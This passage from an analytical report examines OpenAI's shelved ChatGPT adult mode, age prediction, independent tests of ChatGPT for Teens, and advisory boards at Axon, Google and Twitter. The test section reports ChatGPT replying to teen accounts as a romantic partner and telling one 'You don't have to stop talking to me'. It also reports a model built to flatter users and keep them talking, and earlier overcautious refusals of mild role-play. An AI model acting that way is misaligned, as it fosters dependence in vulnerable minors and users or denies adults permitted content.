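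To restrict adult mode alone, OpenAI could more simply have left the general threshold where it was and required an identity document and a matching selfie from anyone who turned on erotica. If 5 percent of the 900 million adults had wanted the feature, 45 million people would have had to verify their age. Some minors would still have got in through borrowed accounts, but a mistaken age prediction would no longer have been enough to give them access.

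This option would also have created a privacy risk, because passing the check would have linked a person's identity to an interest in erotica, which many people would find more sensitive than proof of age. Persona's deletion of the images would have reduced that risk, but users would still have had to trust both companies to keep the remaining information private.

### ChatGPT for Teens and the October 2026 tests

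Age prediction took on a larger role when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, because the company also uses it to decide who gets that version automatically. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said teenagers would not need to create a new account or change anything (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI expected to finish the rollout within two weeks.

On launch day, Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media and technology for families, published a list of open questions, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. One of the questions was how well OpenAI detected teenagers who had given a false age or were not logged in.

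The group's Youth AI Safety Institute published its tests on 7 October in *ChatGPT for Teens*, which rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The testers used more than 4,000 prompts, about half in the weeks before the launch and half between 25 August and 28 September. They registered most accounts to users aged 13 to 17, so most of the results concern how ChatGPT responds to users already identified as teenagers. Only a smaller test, with accounts registered to 19-year-olds, examined age prediction.

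| Finding | What it concerns | OpenAI's reported reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts registered as 19 never moved to the teen version | Age detection | Prediction uses several signals and can take two weeks |
| ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play | Teen safeguards | None needed |
| ChatGPT still talked like a friend | Teen safeguards | No specific reply |
| Parents of new accounts received no alerts | Teen safeguards | Much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking |
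| ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of warranted crisis referrals | Teen safeguards | Its own data show more hotline information reaching minors |

Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The severe rating makes it unlikely that this funding softened the group's evaluation of OpenAI. The institute also let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but kept control of the findings.

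### How the age-detection test worked

The testers behaved like young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They discussed puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and sometimes said they were 13.

OpenAI did not move any of the accounts to the teen version or ask the testers to verify their age. In some replies ChatGPT correctly gave the user's age as 13, but the account was still treated as an adult's. A parent who saw such a reply might wrongly assume the teen protections were on.

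OpenAI answered that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of simply accepting the age a user states (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). This makes some sense, because an adult might write "I'm 13" as a joke, in a story or while asking on a child's behalf. The company also said that predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks, and that users have additional protections in the meantime, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens.

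A seven-day test can't show that the software would have kept missing the test accounts. The testers saw no new safeguards appear, but that could be because the interim protections were on from the start. The testers were also adults imitating children, and their patterns of use may have differed from those of real teenagers. Several accounts are also too few to estimate an error rate.

Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a 12 percent error rate for accounts like these. If the software had a 12 percent chance of missing each account independently, it would miss three in a row only about once in 580 attempts. The accounts were not independent, though, because the same kind of testing produced them all. The most likely explanation is that the software does much worse with new accounts that give a false age than with minors in general, at least in the first week.

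New accounts would have been a serious problem for adult mode, because a teenager can open one in minutes. If OpenAI had allowed erotica before it finished predicting a user's age, a minor could have used the feature for days. OpenAI could have prevented this by making new users wait or prove their age. It might have done so, since it promised to default to a safer experience when unsure, but the October reply shows that the safer experience for new accounts is weaker than the one for known teenagers.

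Keeping minors off adult accounts has mattered less since OpenAI shelved adult mode, because its rules for ordinary ChatGPT still bar explicit erotica. A 13-year-old with an adult account loses the extra teen protections but does not get an erotic chatbot.

### Safeguards for users OpenAI knows are minors

The safeguard most relevant to adult mode worked well. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT refused every prompt for romantic or sexual role-play on the teenagers' accounts, before and after the launch. If OpenAI had released adult mode and kept this safeguard, minors it correctly identified would probably have had little success getting explicit erotica from their own accounts.

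ChatGPT was less consistent when a prompt only implied a romance. When testers asked "Are you cheating on me?" or said they wanted to buy it new clothes, it answered as though it were their partner. It turned down a user who confessed to a crush, but offered to keep chatting in a friendly way. When a teenager's friends thought the teenager talked to it too much, ChatGPT wrote, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in minors, so even a perfect age check would not have addressed part of the council's first warning.

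The evidence on crisis support is more mixed. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental-health prompts warranted a referral. ChatGPT suggested a hotline, a professional or another medical resource for 77 percent of these before the launch and 74 percent afterwards, a difference of about six prompts. The share of replies that included a crisis hotline fell more, from 33 to 23 percent, but the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. The clinical reviewers thought much of the advice was sound.

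The institute acknowledged that OpenAI could also have altered the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the launch may not have caused these changes. OpenAI replied that its larger-scale data showed ChatGPT displaying hotline information to minors more often. That could be true even if ChatGPT missed cases as often as the testers found, because more teenagers might have been discussing a crisis.

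The dispute over parental alerts depends on how long an account had been linked to a parent's. The testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to a parent's account, then discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and updated its help page to explain this. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, but the institute did not say how many, so the finding is weaker than the total number of accounts suggests.

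OpenAI has started publishing its own tests of how its models treat minors. Its launch announcement describes new evaluations covering sexual content, self-harm and eating disorders. They measure what a model writes in difficult conversations with a teenager, not how often OpenAI's software recognises that a user is a teenager.

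## How much the advice counted in OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI heard the council's objections in January 2026 and still intended to launch adult mode. It halted the feature about two months later, when some investors had doubts about it, engineers were struggling to filter out illegal content, and the company was cutting other consumer products. The council may have added to the pressure, but no public evidence shows that its advice changed the outcome.

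### The order of OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI introduced the council only hours before Altman publicly promised erotica for December. Later that autumn, after the promise, the company told The New York Times that it would ask the council how erotica might affect users' well-being, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

This order would matter less if OpenAI had wanted advice only on how to release adult mode safely, because a company can reasonably decide to offer a product and then ask experts how to limit the harm. But the effect of erotica on users also bears on whether to release adult mode at all, and the members evidently gave their view on that too. TechSpot, in its account of Beiermeister's dismissal, reported that the council had asked OpenAI to reconsider the release, according to the Journal's sources.

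Pressure for growth worked against the advice. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. The extracts on Slashdot don't connect this memo to erotica. But Altman had promised erotica for December, and The Decoder, citing the Journal, writes that he suggested it would increase growth and revenue.

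In December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo urging teams to prioritize ChatGPT's core experience through the first quarter of 2026, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*. Simo said adult mode would launch in that same quarter, and in January OpenAI told the council it was going ahead. The new priority therefore did not rule out adult mode at first, although OpenAI later gave it as the main reason for postponing the launch.

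The January advice can't explain the first delay, from December to the first quarter, because Simo had announced it the month before. The earliest decision the advice could have influenced was the postponement in early March. OpenAI publicly cited more urgent work, but according to The Decoder, the company also said that internal concerns and technical challenges had played a role. Newser reports that the Financial Times's sources later said the delay came during an internal debate over whether to scrap adult mode entirely. The company had evidently become less confident since the January meeting, perhaps because of the council's objections, but perhaps because of objections from employees or investors, or the trouble with filtering.

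The Journal first mentioned the council's objections in February, before both the postponement and the halt. But that month's articles, such as Newser's, were mainly about Beiermeister and had at most a sentence about the council.

### The arguments for and against going ahead

Altman mainly argued that adults should decide for themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he called the freedom to use AI as people want "an important part of our mission" and said OpenAI would help users achieve their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". He had not expected the erotica to attract so much attention and wrote that he meant it as "just one example" of more freedom for adults.

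Users had reason to complain. Early versions of ChatGPT often refused even mild romantic role-play, and many people found it stiff and overly cautious, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will be able to safely relax*. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* reports that people had used ChatGPT and its rivals for erotic role-play for years, whether or not the rules allowed it, and had only recently run into refusals. Demand seems widespread. In a September 2025 survey of 1,012 American adults by Vantage Point Counseling Services, nearly one in three reported at least one intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University found that about one in five had chatted with an AI to simulate a romantic partnership, according to Axios.

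TechRadar asks why an erotic story from a chatbot should be treated differently from a romance novel in a bookshop. For a single story, the difference is hard to justify. Most adults can read erotica without harm, and refusing lets down people who wanted something harmless. A company facing lawsuits may overlook them because they rarely sue. OpenAI could also argue that its refusal would not keep erotic chatbots off the market, since competitors already offered them.

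The comparison with R-rated films is weaker. A cinema checks a customer's age and then leaves the adult alone, assuming they know roughly what they are going to see. Users of an erotic chatbot can agree to explicit language, but they can't know whether they will be dependent on it six months later. Someone who is already dependent or suicidal may keep consenting while getting worse. An adult's consent also doesn't protect a teenager who gets in through a mistake or a borrowed account. Fortune reported that Jenny Kim, a partner at the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, accused OpenAI of "using people like guinea pigs" and questioned how it would keep children out.

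Gambling is a closer comparison to adult mode than film is. Many countries let adults gamble but still expect casinos to act when customers can't stop. By the same reasoning, adults' freedom would be a reason to offer erotica with limits and monitoring, but OpenAI published little about either.

The argument about competitors also has a limit, because people have to seek out a companion app, whereas many already used ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as emails and homework. An erotic setting in ChatGPT could reach lonely people who would never have looked for an AI partner.

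Amanda Askell, who works on philosophical questions at the rival company Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted by 404 Media that people often confuse AI erotica with AI romantic relationships. She was more worried about the relationships, because they could leave users vulnerable to the company. This distinction might have narrowed the dispute. An explicit story written on request would satisfy much of the demand for fewer restrictions, while the council's fear of dependence applies much more strongly to a chatbot that plays the same lover every night. OpenAI could have allowed explicit fiction but barred ChatGPT from acting as a user's partner, though a chatbot that adapts to each user might not have followed that rule for long.

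Some of the critics had worked on OpenAI's products. One senior employee left over adult mode, according to Engadget, and told the Financial Times, "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family; you should have human connections." The former employee was talking about what OpenAI should build, and a company can respect adults' private choice to use erotic chatbots without making one.

Altman's principle is a good argument against banning erotica permanently, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was ready to offer erotica in early 2026. Adults would have had the same claim to it a year later, with better safeguards.

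### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

In January, the same month it met the council, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, the most senior employee publicly known to oppose adult mode. She had led the product policy team, which writes the rules for using OpenAI's products and develops ways to enforce them. The Journal's sources said the company fired her early in the month, after a leave of absence, for alleged sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She denies the allegation.

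OpenAI praised Beiermeister's contributions and denied that she left because of any concern she had raised. Landymore quotes this statement with open suspicion in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, and invites readers to connect the allegation with a mentoring programme for women that Beiermeister had started in early 2025. The Journal described the programme, but the summaries of its article do not say that the programme was the basis of the complaint.

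The timing of Beiermeister's dismissal, which TechRadar calls "difficult to ignore", is weak evidence of retaliation. Adult mode had been controversial inside OpenAI since October, and reviewing such plans was part of Beiermeister's job, so a dismissal that winter for any reason would probably have followed an objection. OpenAI's denial is also weak evidence against it, because a company that had fired someone for dissent would be unlikely to admit it. It would help to know when the complaint was made and investigated, and who decided to fire Beiermeister, but none of this is public.

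The dismissal could have reduced the council's influence even if it had nothing to do with adult mode. Beiermeister shared the members' concern about minors and could have raised it in meetings that outside advisers don't attend. Colleagues who noticed the timing may also have become more careful about objecting. If so, the effect was limited, since employees were still arguing weeks later over whether to scrap the feature.

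### Earlier warnings from OpenAI's own staff

OpenAI had set aside advice about emotional dependence before. After OpenAI's 981-person trial with MIT, its safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team. Three employees said some people at the company considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI left the idea alone for months, then returned to it after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

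The doubts about the study were partly justified, because it could not show that heavy use had caused the worse outcomes. But a reminder to take a break is easy to add, and easy to remove if it doesn't work, so modest evidence should have been enough to try one. Altman later promised erotica without any published evidence about how it would affect ChatGPT's users.

In spring 2025, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also warned that a new model was too eager to flatter users and keep conversations going. OpenAI overruled the team after A/B testing, in which different users get different versions of a product, showed that people kept coming back.

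In both cases, as with the council, OpenAI heard a warning about attachment to ChatGPT and did not act on it at the time. This makes it more plausible that public pressure moved the company when private advice had not. However, reporters investigating a failure tend to look for ignored warnings, and advice that OpenAI quietly accepted is less likely to reach a newspaper. The company did use individual council members' advice on parental controls.

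### The reported causes of the halt

Reports from March 2026 name at least eight possible causes for OpenAI's decisions. The table lists the source and timing of each, and how OpenAI would probably have behaved if that cause had been decisive.

| Reported cause | Source | Timing | What you would expect if it had been decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council's advice | The Journal's sources, through The Decoder | January | A pause soon after the meeting |
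| Employees' objections | The Financial Times's sources, through The Star | From October | An early halt, and less work on other features that encourage attachment |
| Investors' doubts | The Financial Times's sources, through The Next Web | Undated; reported in late March | A halt when OpenAI was courting investors |
| Illegal content in tests | The Financial Times's sources, through Engadget | During development | More engineering and a later launch |
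| Age-detection errors | The Financial Times and the Journal | From December | A launch that depended on better software or identity checks |
| Lawsuits over deaths | The Next Web and The Star, as background | From August 2025 | Cuts to other intimate features |
| The Grok image scandal | Axios | Around the turn of the year | A halt in January |
| The turn to core products | OpenAI, through Engadget | From December; stronger in March | Cuts to unrelated products at the same time |

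OpenAI's turn to core products fits the events best. On 24 March the company announced the end of Sora, its video app, and it was scaling back Instant Checkout, a feature for shopping inside ChatGPT. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) counts adult mode as the third consumer product from which OpenAI retreated within days. TechSpot reported that the company gave the same reason for shelving adult mode as for ending Sora. Executives had begun calling such projects "side quests". The council has no known connection with the decisions on Sora and shopping.

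But a lack of time or money doesn't fully explain the decision. Sora used a lot of computing power for the revenue it earned, while a text-only adult mode would have been much cheaper to run. OpenAI had also been prioritizing its core product since December without dropping adult mode. And if OpenAI had only wanted to free up its engineers, it would not have needed to mention the missing evidence about emotional attachment.

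Investors' doubts also fit the timing of the halt well. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". OpenAI had announced $110 billion of new investment in February, and Axios believed the company was preparing to go public. The Next Web reported that OpenAI listed the lawsuits over users' deaths among the main risks to its business in a document for investors the week of the halt.

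If one in every thousand of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users began paying $20 a month because of erotica, OpenAI would earn roughly $216 million a year. If one in a hundred did, it would earn about $2.2 billion. Investors who saw little upside presumably expected something closer to the lower figure, or thought that a scandal could cost more than either.

The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive, but this is its own judgement. The reports don't say which investors complained, when they did so or how much of the company they owned. Gus Hurwitz, a law and technology scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, also saw the halt mainly as "simply a pure business decision" and told Axios that it was a bad time to alarm potential investors. Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who like Hurwitz claimed no inside knowledge, emphasised public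 pressure over child safety and mental health, which had been growing since October.

The Grok scandal and the lawsuits probably mattered mostly because of their effect on investors. Users of xAI's Grok had made sexual images of real people, including children, and British regulators opened investigations. OpenAI planned only text, so adult mode would not have caused the same harm, but it could easily have drawn the same press coverage. The scandal wasn't enough to stop the project in January, when OpenAI told the council it would go ahead. Fear of lawsuits doesn't fully explain the postponement either, because the families suing mostly blame ChatGPT's warmth and flattery, and OpenAI was still working on its personality when it postponed adult mode.

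The technical problems explain the delays better than they explain the halt. According to The Next Web, the illegal content appeared when engineers trained models on data that included sexual material. A problem like that can easily delay a team by several months. But the long-term research into emotional attachment that OpenAI now said it wanted would neither solve that problem nor make age prediction more accurate. Simo had openly linked the first delay to age prediction, but by March OpenAI was defending the error rate as normal for the industry, and it could have required identity documents if age prediction had been the only obstacle.

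Employees probably had more influence than the council because they had to build the feature, could resign, and took part in the internal debate. Some asked how an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting humanity. According to Futurism, Altman's promise had also caught many employees and executives unprepared, which ruled out an imminent launch. But staff had objected for months before the company stopped, so their opposition alone was not decisive.

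OpenAI's official reason for the halt is the one closest to the council's argument. The company said it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment, and the council members' first objection had been about dependence. But OpenAI's employees had also warned about compulsive use and damage to real relationships, so the similarity doesn't show whose argument persuaded the company. OpenAI may also have cited research because it sounds better in public than a complaint from investors.

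OpenAI was blunter about another product in September 2026, when it withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It made no such statement about adult mode. In March it said only that it did not yet know enough about the effects.

### Was the advice ignored?

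OpenAI may have ignored the council's advice, considered it only after it leaked, or treated it as one of several reasons for its decisions.

The case that OpenAI ignored the council rests on the company's response in January, when members asked it to reconsider and it told them it would proceed. In early March it still said that adult mode was coming. This is strong evidence that the advice did not persuade the people in charge when they heard it. But the advice may still have had an effect later, since executives can reject an argument in a heated meeting and take it more seriously when engineers or investors raise similar worries.

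The leak may have brought forward a decision that was already likely, by making it riskier to go ahead. Investors already worried about OpenAI's reputation would have read in mid-March that its own experts feared a "sexy suicide coach", and OpenAI halted adult mode about ten days later. But by then it had already withdrawn the launch date, after considering whether to cancel the feature. It also stopped Sora in the same week, partly for the same reasons. If the article had been decisive, the people who explained the halt to the Financial Times might have been expected to mention the advisers, but the news agencies' summaries of its report name only employees and investors.

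The third reading, that the advice was one cause among several, is the most plausible, partly because it claims the least. If every council member had approved of adult mode in January, OpenAI would still have had unreliable age detection, doubtful investors, a plan to cut side projects and models that produced illegal content, and it probably would not have launched by the end of March. Judging by its answer in January, OpenAI would have released the feature despite the council's objections if it had worked well and investors had liked it.

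The advice was therefore not enough to stop adult mode, and probably not necessary for that either. It could still have helped less visibly, by letting employees who opposed the feature point out that the company's own experts agreed with them. The warning also created a legal risk, because if a user had died after erotic conversations with ChatGPT, the family's lawyers could have argued that OpenAI launched the feature after all its advisers had told it not to. Either effect would have given the council some influence without any formal power, but there are no reports that OpenAI's executives or lawyers thought about it this way.

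The council's warnings are relevant even if the halt was a business decision, because investors worried about OpenAI's reputation largely for the same reason the council objected, which was that an erotic chatbot might harm children or vulnerable adults. But if OpenAI stopped for the investors' reasons, its decision depended on how much money erotica was likely to make. It might have gone ahead with a more profitable version of adult mode that posed the same risks to users.

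### Adult mode in December 2026

Adult mode still appears to be on hold. The most recent dated report, in A Crítica on 6 September, described it as postponed, not cancelled. By early December, no launch, new date or formal cancellation had been reported. The results of the research OpenAI said it needed are not public.

The launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August partly removed one obstacle, because OpenAI now has a separate version for users it identifies as minors. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that by releasing the teen version, OpenAI admitted that it can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. OpenAI could answer that adults are entitled to choices that teenagers are not, which is the principle Altman used to defend erotica. The company repeated that principle when it postponed adult mode in early March and has not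 publicly renounced it since.

Tracey Follows, a futurist who spoke to Axios after the halt, expected most large AI companies to stay out of erotica and leave the market to smaller, more entrepreneurial firms. OpenAI, however, has promised to make a product decision after it does the research, without saying what result would lead it to release or abandon adult mode.

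## Advisory boards at other technology companies

The closest precedent for OpenAI's dispute with its council is at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. In 2022 Axon's AI ethics board advised against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. The company announced a Taser drone anyway, nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Google and Twitter also ended advisory bodies in public disputes, but neither dispute began with a product the advisers had opposed.

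### Axon's Taser drone

Axon created its board in 2018 and appointed academics, lawyers, activists and former police chiefs. They could only advise, but the company had promised to consult them before making major decisions or announcements about products the board covered. The arrangement worked fairly well for several years. Axon announced in 2019 that it would not put facial recognition in its body cameras, and it also dropped a tool for collecting social media data. Both decisions followed the board's advice, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), a press release from the New York University centre that supplied the board's staff.

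In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on drones and robots. The members studied the idea for more than a year. *Axon's Project ION* (2023), by Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, is an account of that work by members who later resigned. The members considered only the use they found most persuasive, replacing a gun when an officer could not safely approach an armed person. The Taser of the time had a maximum range of 25 feet, so officers in that position often used firearms.

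The board designed a trial with every safeguard it wanted. A human would make each decision to fire, a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon first, and police would need approval from legislators. Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce the use of force. Only three studies supported conclusions about cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, officers used force 10 percent more often after they received Tasers and did not use their guns less.

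The members then voted eight to four against even this limited trial. The minority thought the drone was worth testing in a few cities under the safeguards, because American police were shooting and killing more than 1,000 people a year. The majority agreed that the drone could save lives but doubted police forces would follow the safeguards. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and many enforce their own rules poorly.

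Less than three weeks after the vote, an Axon employee emailed the board's chair, law professor Barry Friedman. The company was about to present Taser drones as an answer to school shootings, a week after a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never evaluated that use and had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Friedman repeatedly urged Axon to wait. Chief executive Rick Smith announced the plan on 2 June in a press release that mentioned the board's earlier opposition after about 1,200 words. Smith told Protocol he agreed that many questions needed answers and said he had gone public to broaden the discussion.

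The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) confirms the eight-to-four vote and lists nine names. The accompanying press release describes a 13-member board, but the later account by Friedman and colleagues puts the total at twelve, which matches the vote. One of the nine, Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the trial, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*. The 2023 account identifies another, Miles Brundage, as OpenAI's head of policy research.

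The nine Axon advisers wrote that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before. They resigned because the company had rushed ahead with a much more sweeping plan and had broken its commitment to consult them. OpenAI had made no comparable public promise to its council.

The resignations probably triggered Axon's pause. Smith announced the pause on Sunday 5 June, the day before the members published their statement, but one of them had already told Reuters that nine were leaving, as UAS Vision reported. Axon had kept promoting the drone despite heavy criticism since Thursday, so public anger alone had not been enough to stop it. The digital-rights group EFF (2022) thanked people who had protested on social media as well as the members who resigned, and the protests may have made the loss of the board more damaging. At OpenAI, the halt came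 about two months after the advice, so the link between them is much weaker.

By January 2023, Axon was again showing drone technology at a company conference, although it described Taser drones in schools as an idea and not a product. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Axon had not shipped any Taser drones but was still exploring them, and that the old board's reports had disappeared from its website. Axon had also created a new advisory council, led by one of its executive vice presidents, which had no public reports on the site.

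The nine members had therefore delayed a product, but a less independent group had replaced them. Axon's wider drone business has kept growing. In November 2026 it agreed a $1.2 billion deal to become the only distributor of Skydio drones to American and Canadian police, according to Roebuck (2026) in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*. Later that month, Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that Americans still had no laws protecting them from armed police drones.

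### Google's and Twitter's councils

Google dissolved its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council before it first met. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced the council's eight members on 26 March 2019. Google wanted their views on difficult questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. The announcement gave the members no power over products or policies.

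Thousands of Google employees then signed an open letter asking the company to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They objected to her views on transgender people, gay rights and immigration, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, saying the council was not the right forum for him. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

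The dispute over Google's AI ethics council, ATEAC, was about who should sit on it, so it isn't evidence of whether Google would have followed the council's advice. Google did lose some scrutiny as a result. Bryson (2019), a member, wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the council would have spent a whole day at its first meeting testing a facial-recognition policy that Google had drafted internally.

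Twitter's Trust and Safety Council was older and much larger. Twitter formed it in 2016, and it came to include about 100 independent organisations that advised on problems such as hate speech, child exploitation, suicide and self-harm, according to the Associated Press' *Musk's Twitter disbands its Trust and Safety advisory group*. The members were volunteers and included the Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity. Former members explained in CDT's *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022) that they commented on Twitter's policies and products but made no decisions about particular posts or accounts.

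In December 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, three members of its advisory council resigned and said that users' safety was declining. Twitter dissolved the council by email the following week, shortly before a scheduled meeting. It told the members that the council was "not the best structure" for bringing in outside views. The change of owner most likely explains the decision, because Twitter had kept the council for six years under earlier management.

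### How advisers gain influence without formal power

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, list ways to pressure a company that has no legal duty to follow its advisers. The advisers can publish their conclusions or resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can object. Most of these happened in some form at Axon, Google or Twitter, with very different results.

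Axon's board learned of the Taser drone early enough to study it for a year. The members valued this access partly because it let them tell legislators and the public what police suppliers were considering. But they had signed non-disclosure agreements covering future products. They could publish their account in 2023 because Axon had announced the drone, and they left out any product information that was not already public. If Axon had developed the drone in secret, the members might not have been able to publish their objections.

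If OpenAI's council members signed similar agreements, they could probably have criticised the idea of erotica in public, because Altman had already announced it, but they could not have described what OpenAI showed them in January.

Axon had agreed that the board could publish a full report on the drone, and on the day of the announcement it posted the board's critical response on Twitter. Friedman and colleagues later set out the arguments of both the majority of eight and the minority of four, along with the safeguards the board wanted if Axon went ahead anyway. Because these reasons are public, an outsider can learn more from the divided vote than from the reported unanimity of OpenAI's council.

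Resigning puts more pressure on a company, but advisers can do it only once and lose their access when they leave. Its effect also depends on whether the company wants to keep them. Axon changed its plans when most of its advisory board resigned, whereas Twitter responded to three resignations by dismissing the rest of its council. Former Twitter advisers said in a statement published by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 that Twitter's leaders had amplified false claims about the council and that the members who resigned had suffered a great deal of abuse. No member of OpenAI's council is known to have resigned, or threatened to, over adult mode.

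Advisers can also influence a company through people with more power over it. After the resignations at Axon, the Jubitz Family Foundation proposed that shareholders vote to stop the development of Taser drones. It said the company had not meaningfully consulted its advisory board, and warned of lawsuits and damage to Axon's reputation. Some of OpenAI's investors had similar worries about adult mode.

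### What research on board design recommends

Schuett and colleagues examine the choices a company faces when it sets up an ethics board. The most important one for a dispute like OpenAI's is whether the board's decisions are binding. A company can sign a contract with a separate board to follow its decisions, but the worst legal consequence of breaking that contract is liability for the breach. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to give up that much control. In 2023 they knew of only one board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about content.

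Much of Schuett and colleagues' other advice applies to boards without such powers. They recommend that a company should not be able to remove members for their substantive decisions, and that the board should be able to call its own meetings at short notice. Senior experts are especially useful on an advisory board because executives are more likely to take them seriously. A board also needs its own sources of information, since a company can withhold facts, delay them or bury them in long documents. Schuett and colleagues suggest building relationships with a few trusted employees.

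Axon paid each board member $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each meeting attended, and travel expenses. The board officially met only twice a year, with further contact in between. Direct payment gives a company some leverage over its advisers, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, for example through a trust that the company funds several years in advance.

They also warn that a board can make a company less careful if other teams rely on it and check risks less thoroughly themselves. This would be a serious problem for a small council that meets occasionally and sees only what the company chooses to show it.

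These recommendations are sensible, but Schuett and colleagues base them on reasoning and examples and do not measure whether boards that follow them prevent more harm. Axon's board had its own staff, a chair from outside the company, a right to be consulted and a record of public reports, and Axon bypassed it anyway. These features did make the breach obvious. The members had a year of documented work to publish and could point to a specific promise that Axon had broken, whereas OpenAI's council had no such promise to point to.

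### The case for boards that only advise

Smith defended the limits on the power of Axon's advisory board in a question-and-answer session the day after announcing the drone. He wrote that the board existed to bring in people sceptical of the police, because Axon's business was making police tools. He argued that if the board had power over the company, Axon would have to balance it with more members favourable to policing, which would defeat the board's purpose.

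This argument was convenient for a chief executive who had just overruled the board, but it is fairly good. A company will choose its advisers more cautiously if they can block a product, and it may appoint a friendlier board or none at all. OpenAI might not have given a veto to eight researchers and clinicians, or might have picked eight who were less likely to use it.

Outside advisers also bring knowledge that a company lacks. Bryson wrote that Google had looked for people who knew things it did not, would say exactly what they thought, and would change their minds when they learned something new. Employees may have the same knowledge but more to lose by being blunt. But advisers can be candid only if they trust the company, and the former Twitter advisers said Twitter's leaders had destroyed that trust.

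Purely advisory boards also leave responsibility with the company, which has the information, makes the money and can be sued. When the public misunderstood this about Twitter's council, people abused its members over decisions that Twitter had made, and the members had to explain that they had never decided what happened to particular posts. If OpenAI's council had held a veto and approved adult mode, OpenAI could have shared the blame for any harm with eight part-time advisers.

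### The charge of ethics-washing

Critics use the term "ethics-washing" for adopting ethical principles mainly for public relations, and the charge applies equally well to expert boards. A company benefits from its members' reputations when it announces a board and loses little if it later ignores the board's advice. OpenAI has named its council in posts about new safety features but has not publicly acknowledged the council's opposition to adult mode.

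The objection can apply even when everyone involved is sincere. Max Isaacs, a lawyer who worked with Axon's board, told The Markup that relying on companies to set up such boards was a problem. Ryan Calo, one of the nine who resigned, said that commercial pressure easily overrides ethics because ethics is not legally binding, and that the law has to be a backstop. A board that seems effective could delay such laws by persuading legislators that a company is already under control.

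The choice of members can also give a board more authority than it deserves. When Axon set up its board, EFF (2018) and others wrote that an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it gave a central role to people from the most heavily policed communities. OpenAI's council has a similar gap because the company appointed nobody to represent users who had become dependent on ChatGPT or families who had lost someone.

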